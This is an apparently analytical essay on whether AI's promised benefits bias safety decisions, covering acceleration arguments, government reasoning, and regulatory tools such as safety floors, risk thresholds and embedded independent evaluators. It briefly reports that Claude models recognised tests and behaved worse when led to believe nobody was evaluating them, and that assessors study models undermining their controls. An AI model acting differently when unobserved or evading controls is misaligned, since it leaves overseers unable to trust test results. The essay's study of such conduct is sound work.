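On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down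 or hold back.

It is unclear how many employees have doubts, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But they generally gain from their companies' commercial success, so their doubts deserve more weight than a rival's would. Keeping models for internal use only would also deprive the public of most of the benefits while leaving it exposed to any model that escaped control.

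### The arguments for and against going faster

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argues for acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

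The threshold at which delay becomes worthwhile lies between his two examples. About 62 million people die each year, and cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 80 million of the people now alive. If AI would prevent every death, a year's delay is worthwhile when it removes more than about 0.8 points of risk. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the threshold falls to about 0.08 points. If a year of safety research can remove a tenth of the risk, a delay that starts with the risk at 20% removes two points and is clearly worthwhile. With the risk at 1%, the delay removes only 0.1 points, which is worthwhile only if AI would prevent a small share of deaths.

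Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found. This works when people survive a technology's failures and can learn from them, but not when the technology might kill everyone. One reader pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very quickly, which is a reason against speeding it up.

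Barnett sees no empirical reason to believe that AI systems only pretend to be well behaved. Amodei's second essay appeared on the same day (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it, he reports that one Claude model recognised that researchers were testing it, and that another behaved worse when they altered its internal state so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests, though it does not prove that the models are hiding dangerous goals.

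Another reader suggested developing narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, faster than general-purpose AI. Barnett replied that medical progress depends on the whole economy. More research money in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the industry that liquefies helium for them did not yet exist. He therefore expects most of the benefit to come from AI agents that can do many kinds of work, and thinks their usefulness also makes them dangerous. Even if he is right, a narrow tool with a tenth of the benefit and a hundredth of the risk would be the better choice.

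Olle Häggström takes the opposite side in his essay on Bostrom and Amodei. He credits Amodei with courage for discussing the risks openly but suspects him of motivated reasoning, driven more by a desire for glory than for money. He fears that someone with that motive might launch superintelligence without the world's informed consent. His suspicion is a guess about Amodei's motives, and it does not show that Amodei's arguments are wrong.

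Amodei dismisses the theory that AI will inevitably seek power, partly because he thinks people who do not build AI underestimate how often neat theories fail. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned from experience why this theory will fail, he should explain why. Amodei does give one reason, that training seems to give models a range of humanlike personalities rather than a single goal. But he concedes that some of those personalities could be destructive, so his reason undermines the claim that disaster is inevitable without showing that it is unlikely. Häggström also calls Amodei's position accelerationist, but this overlooks Amodei's support for safety laws and for restricting chip exports to autocracies. Amodei hopes the export restrictions would give democracies a few extra years to build AI more carefully.

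### What governments gave as their reasons

California's SB 1047 was the first major American bill aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It covered harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

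Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also warned against curtailing innovation that serves the public good, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The promised benefits were one stated reason for the veto, but the record does not show whether they were the deciding one.

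The federal government put benefits first more openly. Vice-President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It described a race for global dominance, and proposed removing regulations that hinder AI and steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. To address catastrophic risk, officials also proposed testing whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or nuclear weapons, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and funding research on how to understand and control AI. But they did not estimate the size of the risk or explain how much of it the benefits would justify.

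The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that banks use to judge borrowers. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and because it wanted to reduce costs for business. The delay had little to do with catastrophic risk. Separate duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models cover large-scale "systemic" risks, and these had applied since August 2025. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images.

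Amodei complained in January 2026 that AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, even though he thought the danger was much closer than in 2023. The American public was less enthusiastic. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, cited by Our World in Data, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

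These figures suggest that many Americans would prefer more caution than the federal government has shown. They do not measure how much risk people would accept for a cure for cancer. Pollsters could measure this better by describing a particular benefit and how long it would be delayed, then asking what chance of catastrophe would make the delay worthwhile.

### What AI has delivered so far

AI has already met one part of Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems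 in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

The wider economy has changed less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Axios reported that month that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. Building a data centre counts as output whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive. Growth has not come close to the 10% to 20% a year that Amodei's second essay considers.

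AI's medical benefits are arriving only as fast as clinical trials allow. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a 12-week trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with generative AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients across four groups, too few to show that the drug prolongs life. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced success in two late-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that scientists had found with the help of computer simulation. Doctors could already prescribe a pill that acts on the same enzyme, so zasocitinib adds less benefit than it would if patients had no alternative.

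These results do not refute Amodei, whose 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives and who expects even a very effective drug to need about a year of trials. The mathematics supports his forecast of what AI would be able to do. It is much weaker evidence for how quickly cures would follow, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while doctors must wait to see whether patients recover. Stronger capabilities also do not show that AI is safer, as the delay to Astra illustrates.

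### Separating benefits from competition

| Decision | Evidence that promised benefits mattered | Evidence that rivals or national security mattered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 case against a permanent halt | strong: "upside" was the stated reason | some: it also thought a halt impossible |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | none stated | strong: a rival's conduct triggers it |
| Anthropic's new policy, 2026 | some: benefits must exceed costs | strong: a stated reason for the change |
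| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | some: a secondary reason | weak: a mention of California's leading companies |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | strong | strong: a race for global dominance |
| EU postponement, 2026 | some: lower costs for business | weak: general concern about competitiveness |

Competition is the better-documented reason the companies changed their policies, but they compete largely because the expected gains are so large. Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it, and by this he means trillions of dollars a year and military power as well as cures. A company can therefore be sincere in citing its rivals even when the same expected gains led all of them to compete.

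In August 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, but Anthropic did not slow its development broadly. This did not break Anthropic's promises, which apply only to models that could automate AI research and require strong evidence about all its competitors. It suggests that a single rival's caution is not enough to make others slow down, so fear of rivals may not fully explain why companies accept AI's risks. The evidence is weak, because it involves only one delayed release and OpenAI might have continued its internal work.

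The AI cases do poorly on the first of the five checks, independence. Anthropic's staff draft its risk reports, and the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Newsom and the White House offered no independent estimate of the risk either.

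On the second check, Anthropic raised its main estimate after the cybersecurity incidents rather than lowering it without new evidence. However, in July 2026 it redefined its threshold for automated research. A dramatic boost from AI tools no longer counts as crossing the threshold if overall progress stays steady or slows, unless models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim, but the change lets its models do much more of the research before they trigger the strictest recommendations.

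Anthropic mainly compares taking part in the AI race with a race that continues without it. Amodei rejects a joint slowdown because he thinks authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could enforce an agreement. These obstacles may prevent a complete halt, but they do not rule out short delays at the most dangerous stages, which his proposed chip controls would make easier.

Anthropic does best on publishing unwelcome evidence. Mowshowitz reports that in August it disclosed that an error had left biological-weapons filters off for almost a year in work by outside contractors, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. It also admitted that it had accidentally trained models on transcripts of AI systems deceiving their developers. It disclosed all this voluntarily, although it withheld other details. The Atomic Energy Commission was much less open about its 1965 accident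 study.

Many of the people exposed to AI's risks could share in new medicines, but investors and governments would receive much of the money and power that drive the race to develop AI. Voters have had some influence through their legislatures, and California and New York have passed transparency laws. These laws help people learn what risks a company is taking but do not let them refuse those risks.

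## Which rules keep a promised benefit from biasing a safety judgement?

Anthropic estimates the risk of its own models, decides whether the benefits justify it, and earns money if it decides they do. Telling people in that position to be objective is unlikely to help much, because they may not notice their own bias. A rule can help by specifying in advance which parts of the decision may take benefits into account, or who estimates the risk. Five kinds of rule do this, and some have been in use for decades.

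### A floor that benefits cannot lower

The US Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give the public "adequate protection". In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule on *backfitting*, which means ordering safety changes at plants it has already licensed. In most cases the NRC could order a change only if the safety gain justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider cost.

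The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that also decided the vinyl chloride case, rejected the group's argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). But it struck down the rule because the agency could have used it to let cost influence what counts as adequate protection. The court divided safety measures into two tiers. The NRC must impose whatever adequate protection requires, even on a company that says it can't afford it. The NRC may also require measures beyond adequate protection, and it may weigh costs against benefits only for those additional measures. The NRC's amended 1988 rule follows this division, and the courts upheld it.

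The judges relied partly on a 1973 decision in which the Atomic Energy Commission refused to balance risks against benefits, reasoning that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". They also cited a 1961 Supreme Court case about the breeder reactor near Detroit. Labour unions had feared that regulators would hesitate to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent heavily on construction. The Supreme Court noted, and the unions conceded, that the law barred the commission from considering that investment.

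The main weakness of this floor is that "adequate" has no numerical definition. The D.C. Circuit said that "adequate" does not mean zero risk and left the agency to decide what it does mean. An official who wants more reactors may not openly trade safety for electricity, but can quietly accept a lower standard of adequacy, which outsiders would find hard to prove.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed with the result but worried that in a severe energy shortage, ignoring cost could kill more people than a protective measure saved. He considered such a shortage a remote possibility, but the deaths that economists have linked to expensive electricity in Japan after 2011 suggest that a milder version of his scenario can happen.

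Britain put numbers on its minimum safety standard in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's industrial safety regulator. It followed a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, whose head had recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable so that the public and Parliament could comment. "Tolerable" means that people will live with a risk to secure a benefit, provided that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. It does not mean that they find the risk acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later set out the same framework for other industries.

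| Yearly risk of death to an individual | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | unacceptable whatever the benefits, except for exceptional reasons |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | tolerable for the sake of a benefit, if reduced as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | broadly acceptable |

HSE based the limit for workers on the highest risk that large groups, such as coalface miners, ordinarily accepted, and divided it by ten for the public. Like Chauncey Starr, HSE assumed that people consent to the risks they already run. For new nuclear stations, it chose a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because designers could achieve it.

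HSE also admits that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 a British construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most decisions fall in the middle band, where benefits count.

Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to catastrophes. If a technology gave each of eight billion people a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death, it would meet the limit for members of the public and cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers the risk from an industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this figure from the risk at a group of chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

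That limit allows an expected 0.01 deaths a year from accidents that kill exactly 50 people. Applying the same expected loss to the death of everyone on Earth gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. No test could show that a technology meets it. HSE designed the criterion for industrial sites and warns against applying it directly to very different risks. A floor for technologies that might cause a global catastrophe would need its own level, and a safety agency has no special authority to choose it. HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

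### A tolerance that varies openly with the benefit

A regulator can instead let the promised benefit change how much risk it tolerates, but state the size of the change. The US Food and Drug Administration normally wants a trial result so good that an ineffective drug would produce it by chance no more than 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked whether one threshold suits every disease.

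"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" compares the harm from two mistakes in drug approval. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects for nothing, and rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease, which does more harm when the disease is deadlier. Using American data on the burden of each disease, the paper calculates the limit on an ineffective drug's chance of approval that would minimise the expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the limit is between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this standard, the usual limit of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

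A simplified example shows why the best threshold differs so much. Suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and trials at the 2.5% threshold detect 80% of those that do. Out of 100 candidates, the regulator would approve about one useless drug and reject ten effective ones. With the same trials and a threshold of 28%, it would approve 14 useless drugs but reject fewer than one effective drug. If rejecting an effective drug does ten times as much harm as approving a useless one, the looser threshold reduces total harm by about four-fifths. If approving a useless drug does ten times as much harm, the looser threshold makes total harm about six times as great.

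Setting the risk threshold according to the expected benefit lets the benefit affect the decision without changing how anyone interprets the trial. Officials who can argue openly for a higher tolerance also have less reason to understate the risk. But a company that exaggerates how much its drug would help can obtain a looser threshold than the evidence justifies.

The method also suits drugs better than catastrophes. A bad drug harms a limited number of people, most of whom agreed to take it. Doctors can notice the harm, and the regulator can withdraw the drug. Jones's model applies similar reasoning to human extinction, which nobody could observe and then correct. Its answer also depends heavily on one assumption about how people value extra wealth. An explicit formula lets readers see that assumption but doesn't show whether it is right.

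### Correcting the promised benefit

If the promised benefit is inflated, even an open trade-off will permit too much risk. The best evidence of inflated promises comes from transport. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared forecast and actual use for 210 projects in 14 countries. On average, railways carried 51% fewer passengers than their promoters had forecast. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but actual traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast.

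*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that rail projects cost on average 45% more than estimated. If benefits are proportional to passenger numbers, the two errors together mean that a railway forecast to return $1.50 of benefit for each dollar of cost would return about 50 cents.

*Reference-class forecasting* adjusts promised benefits using the record of similar projects. The forecaster collects past projects of the same type, works out how far their results differed from their forecasts, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. In 2004 the British government began using the method for transport costs. A rail promoter who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 57% to the basic estimate. The promoter of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had estimated its cost at £320 million, including a reserve, while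 the method gave an estimate of £400 million.

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016), Batselier and Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration better than the usual techniques.

Critics dispute Flyvbjerg's explanation for the errors more than the method itself. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, object that he measures overruns from early estimates, made before planners have settled what to build, so some of the extra cost pays for a larger or different project. They also argue that he lacks evidence for his claim that promoters often mislead deliberately. Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the early estimate is the right baseline because governments rely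 on it when they decide to build. This reply is persuasive for a safety regulator, who needs to know how wrong such promises usually are, whether or not anyone lied.

Medicine has a similar record. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) found in *Estimation of Clinical Trial Success Rates and Related Parameters* that 13.8% of drug programmes that start clinical trials end in approval. A drug entering trials that would save 10,000 lives if approved therefore has an expected benefit of about 1,380 lives, and can justify about a seventh of the risk it could if approval were certain. Like the correction for the optimizer's curse, this moves an individual forecast towards the average for its type.

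The choice of comparison is the weak point. Someone could check the promise that AI will compress decades of medical progress into a few years against drug programmes, earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, or past predictions about AI, and each would give a different answer. Relying on the past can also make a forecast too low. A forecast of AI's progress in mathematics based on how often people solved famous problems before 2026 would have been far too low. Promoters will argue that their technology is another exception, and the regulator should ask them for evidence.

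### Assessors who do not depend on the promoter

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors to randomly selected factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and some of their measurements were repeated as a check. Auditors under the ordinary system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

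The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much independent payment achieves without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe. But the experiment is unusually direct evidence that an auditor's incentives affect what the auditor reports. Congress acted on a similar concern when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

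AI companies began admitting outside assessors to their offices in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed some of the company's risk reports. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

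The arrangement soon produced an unwelcome finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how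 to combine them.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left less out. It stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions. Greater access in the later exercise may partly explain the difference, since evaluators who see more confidential information have more to leave out.

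OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but thought the company seemed to be retreating from that promise.

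Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the longer projects. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and may publicly explain the limits on their work. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show how much control a company can keep:

- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
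- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and whether it got it.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. OpenAI's most powerful models are internal, so the public will learn least about the systems that may be most dangerous.

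The assessors at both companies also work by invitation. They cannot stop a release, and an organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to offend the company, even if it accepts no money. A law like the one that made the nuclear safety panel permanent would protect AI assessors better than any individual agreement.

### Limits fixed before the benefits are known

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a finished model knows exactly what it would lose by withholding it. If the company sets a limit before training begins, the benefit is more distant and less likely to bias the choice. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung examine two ways to write such a limit. A *risk threshold* sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. A developer might decide, for example, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack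 that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. A *capability threshold* requires extra safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly limit what people care about, but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of harm reliably. It therefore recommends that companies first set a risk threshold, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also argues that regulators should ultimately set the tolerable risk.

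The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits the companies that sign it to part of this approach. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. For each major danger, including biological weapons and loss of human control, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do. It must explain which tiers it would accept, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also record how and why it changes its framework. But the code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own tolerance.

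A company can also easily rewrite the limits it sets for itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown. It may have good reasons to do so, since early limits rest on poor information. A model that turned out to cure a deadly disease might even justify a higher risk tolerance. But the company that would profit from the change should not approve it. A regulator could require the company to publish its reasons and give outsiders time to respond before any looser limit takes effect.

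### When nobody can measure the probability

The rules address different checks for distortion, and they do not all depend on a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Checks it mainly serves | Does it need the probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | fair treatment of exposed people | yes for a numerical limit, no for a required safeguard |
| Openly varying tolerance | new evidence for any lower risk estimate | yes |
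| Reference-class forecasting | comparison with alternatives | no, but it corrects only the benefit |
| Independent assessors | disinterested estimates and publication | no |
| Limits fixed in advance | new evidence for any lower risk estimate | yes for a risk threshold, no for a capability threshold |

A regulator can still use a numerical floor under some uncertainty if it adds a margin. In 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimated the yearly chance of a large release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million. It assumed the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100,000, to allow for human error and other factors it could not quantify. A tenfold margin was reasonable for a machine that engineers understood well, but any such margin would be arbitrary for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

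Under the broader approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially about irreversible harm, and may give more attention to an accident's potential severity than to its likelihood. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, the framework implies that its three bands cover risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". But when a risk can't be quantified, officials have to place it in a band by judgement, and a promised benefit can influence that judgement as easily as any other.

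Even when a risk has not been measured, it can determine who bears the burden of proof. Fischhoff proposed that failing a formal test should create a presumption against a technology rather than an automatic ban. Its promoters would then have to improve the trade-off between risks and benefits for the people it affects or show why it deserves an exception. If the technology could cause a catastrophe, they might have to demonstrate a particular safeguard, such as a containment system that still works after an operator's mistake.

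Capability thresholds and independent assessors work well together because an assessor can test what a model does without knowing the odds of disaster. METR's doubt about Anthropic's July models is an early example. But Anthropic's executives make the final decision, and METR's disagreement does not oblige them to do anything.
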